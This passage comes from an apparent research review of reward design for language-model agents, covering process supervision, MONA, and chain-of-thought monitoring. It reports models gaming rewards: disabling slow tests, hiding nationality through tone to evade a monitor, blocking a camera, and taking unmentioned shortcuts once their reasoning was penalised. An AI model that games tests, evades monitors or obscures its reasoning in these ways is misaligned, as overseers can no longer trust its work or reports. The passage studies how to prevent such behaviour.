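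If the bug-fixing agent already succeeds in at least a few per cent of attempts, the final reward is the natural starting point. If it succeeds less often, milestones are probably the safest addition, provided the project has enough tests to mark real stages of progress. A judge can help an agent learn to use its tools, but Zhao and colleagues' results are a good reason to remove the judge later.

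### What rests on analogy

The older work on process reward models (PRMs) applies most directly, because a judge that scores individual turns is a PRM. Liu and colleagues concluded from maths and coding studies that outcome rewards can beat PRMs in online training. The video agents showed the same overall pattern while the weight on the judge's scores stayed fixed.

The argument about crossing trajectories also partly applies here. Cheikhi and Russo proved that TD's advantage comes from data shared between trajectories that meet, and GiGPO also gets its extra information from trajectories that meet. But GiGPO compares observed returns and never bootstraps, so its success doesn't show whether TD would work for these agents.

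The best-known worry about per-step objectives is that bootstrapping errors build up over a long horizon, but this still applies to language-model agents only by analogy. Yang and colleagues found that almost all reinforcement learning for language models uses Monte Carlo credit and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. ProCredit measures progress directly. Tao and colleagues take differences between neighbouring estimates, but they freeze the model that makes the estimates, so an error at one turn can't spread to others through training. Park and colleagues' combination lock gives a reason to expect a bootstrapped critic to have trouble over hundreds of turns, but none of these agent experiments tests this.

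Even more caution is warranted with GFlowNet results. GFlowNets mostly avoid the bias that Baird's double sampling removes, because each action leads to a fixed next state. Agents would face that bias, because a shell command can time out and a website can change. The advantage of trajectory balance on molecules and bit strings is therefore weak evidence about agents that use unreliable tools.

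## Step supervision as a guard against gaming the result, 2022 to 2026

Even with perfectly reliable tools, a reward computed from the result reinforces every route to that result, including routes that a person would reject. Suppose the bug-fixing agent edits the test configuration at command 12 so that the slowest tests no longer run, and the remaining tests pass at command 100. A whole-trajectory objective then makes that edit more likely. This can happen without training diverging or collapsing, while the gradients show little noise and the reward rises steadily. Some safety researchers therefore favour supervising steps to discourage such behaviour, a reason that has little to do with variance or horizons.

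### Judging decisions in advance

Ought (2022), a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, made this case by contrasting outcome-based and process-based systems. Developers train an outcome-based system end to end on its final results. They build a process-based system from smaller tasks that people can understand, and supervise each reasoning step directly. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from the eventual returns on its trades and hiring decisions, while a process-based one would imitate decisions that a human supervisor, aided by AI tools, judged to be good beforehand.

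People already trust some things because they understand how those things work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

Ought argues that long-range forecasting and policy need a training signal other than final results, because nobody can wait 30 years to find out whether a 30-year forecast was right. It also makes a safety argument. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies that can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. Ought expects that as systems become more capable, they will eventually take the easiest route to a high score, even if it involves compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution. People may be able to avoid this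 if they build each component to fill a role they understand.

Ought also recognized that a developer can almost always improve a chosen metric by training the whole system end to end, but that the parts then lose their separate meanings. Ought hoped that rejecting such changes could protect process-based systems, but a commenter doubted that anyone would keep to that rule under pressure for better results. That doubt looks reasonable in hindsight, since many of the successful agents in the previous section learned from tests run at the end.

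### How MONA removes the reward for a set-up move

Scoring each step doesn't by itself give the protection Ought wanted. If ordinary reinforcement learning adds the step scores to a final reward, the agent learns steps that both look good and lead to a high final reward, and these may include a well-disguised hack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a method that also changes which rewards can affect which steps. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where two or more steps together produce a high return that none of them could produce alone.

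In one experiment, a language model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that has to pass those tests. A second language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. One problem is to write a function that checks whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, they can all be correct, yet a function that always returns "true" will pass them.

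The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose varied tests and simple tests both earn 0.09, and the code then passes 60% of the varied tests or all of the simple ones.

| Credit for writing the tests | Varied tests | Simple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| MONA | 0.09 | 0.09 |

MONA works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
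2. An overseer forecasts how useful that action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The action's credit is this approval plus any immediate reward. No later reward changes it.

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but the overseer has to see why each step is useful. In this example, MONA removes the extra 0.40 that made simple tests attractive, but doesn't penalise them. If simple tests also scored higher for correctness, MONA would favour them too.

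Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

### Why TD learning isn't myopic

TD learning also updates one step at a time, but this doesn't guard against long schemes, because the target of each update includes an estimate of future reward.

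| Method | Training signal for an action | Source of information about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + … + r_H | The rewards that followed |
| One-step TD | r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) | A critic trained on the rewards that followed |
| MONA | r_{t+1} + approval(s_t, a_t) | An overseer's forecast |

Once simple tests have led to high scores a few times, the critic's estimate for the state after writing them rises towards 1. The next update passes that value back to the decision to write them. One-step bootstrapping can therefore delay credit for a set-up move but not prevent it.

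Potential-based shaping doesn't protect against gaming the result either, because if the best policy under the original reward is a hack, it's still the best policy after shaping.

The formulas for TD and MONA have the same form, and the safety difference depends on where the second term comes from. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy. That policy is optimal for the measured reward, so if the reward is flawed, this kind of approval would bring the hack back. It is safer for the approval to equal the expected future reward under a trusted expert's policy. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA then earns at least as much reward as the expert, so it can do better than imitation.

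### Loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran the test-writing task ten times with each method, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and identical rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher measured reward than MONA but wrote worse code, which did badly on good tests that the model had never seen. The starting point was artificial, because the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

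In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on that rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the right decision always matched nationality, but matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English teacher had left over. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers swapped only the nationality label, this model's score fell sharply. MONA's score didn't change and was about the best possible without using nationality.

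The longer task was a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the task when it detects a push. The agent can push in two boxes if it parks a box in front of the camera. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01 and the task lasts at most 50 steps, so pushing in the second box always increases the total reward. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera.

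When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the hack. But a designer would have to find that horizon without knowing what the hack was, which is much harder than finding it on a known grid.

Longer optimisation doesn't always produce a hack. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected the agents to learn, through ordinary reinforcement learning, to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including coded opening bids, but always went back to competing.

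### Approval that looks at the outcome

The overseer's forecast must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each rewrite to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and based approval on the resulting decision. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the rewrite, and its decisions depended on nationality again.

That excludes several outcome-based ways of scoring steps, including *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, VinePPO's restarts and milestone rewards. All of them can improve credit assignment, but they also give a good score to a set-up move that makes a bad route succeed.

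Delegating the forecast to someone cleverer has a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast how well a rewritten loan application would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested replacing the ideal overseer with a learned model. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. The other two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

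| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath notes that the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely does anything also rarely hacks, and that the runs were very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Most settings also had only one run. With more training, the agent could become useful or learn to hack.

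### Penalising the words instead of the act

Reading a language model's written reasoning seems like a good way to catch a bad step, since the model may describe a shortcut before taking it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that this can be far more effective at catching reward hacking in coding tasks than watching only the model's actions and outputs. Such a detector could also be used as a penalty during training.

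A model can change its written reasoning without changing what it does. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests, honest work passes 30% of the time, and a penalty of 1 applies either to reasoning that mentions the shortcut or to taking the shortcut.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on the reasoning | Penalty on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
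| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the penalty is on the reasoning, the best policy is to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Penalising the action instead makes honest work the best policy, but only if the overseer can recognise the shortcut from the action alone.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

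Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. The report also states that solutions with features typical of hacking became 26% more common.

If that 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Judging the run by its vocabulary would have suggested a large improvement.

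In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop discussing hacking, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training on a flawed reward could produce by itself.

A model can also avoid mentioning a factor when there is no penalty for doing so. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through its tone instead. They suspect that the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training.

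MONA might not have prevented Google's accident. If a model's reasoning and its solution count as a single step, they share the same reward, and MONA does not address a silent shortcut within that step.

### What the overseer can judge

MONA has the same limitation in the test-writing task, where the model needs only one step to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to catch, and recommend making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. An overseer's random mistakes mostly average out over training, but the reward hacking of PRMs showed that consistent blind spots do not.

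Myopic training can also keep an agent from learning good actions, even when the overseer is honest and competent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In Go this restriction would do harm without any benefit, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the final reward is flawed, an incomprehensible move that scores well might be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

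Farquhar and colleagues saw a use for MONA where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Their evidence for that use is thin so far, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the longer task was a toy gridworld. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually notice and fix.

Whether this trade helps the bug-fixing agent depends on the command. A reviewer can reject command 12, the edit that disables slow tests, without knowing how the attempt ends. But at command 30 the agent may open a file that seems unrelated and turns out to contain the bug. The final reward would reinforce that choice, while MONA would reinforce it only if the reviewer could see a reason to open that file.
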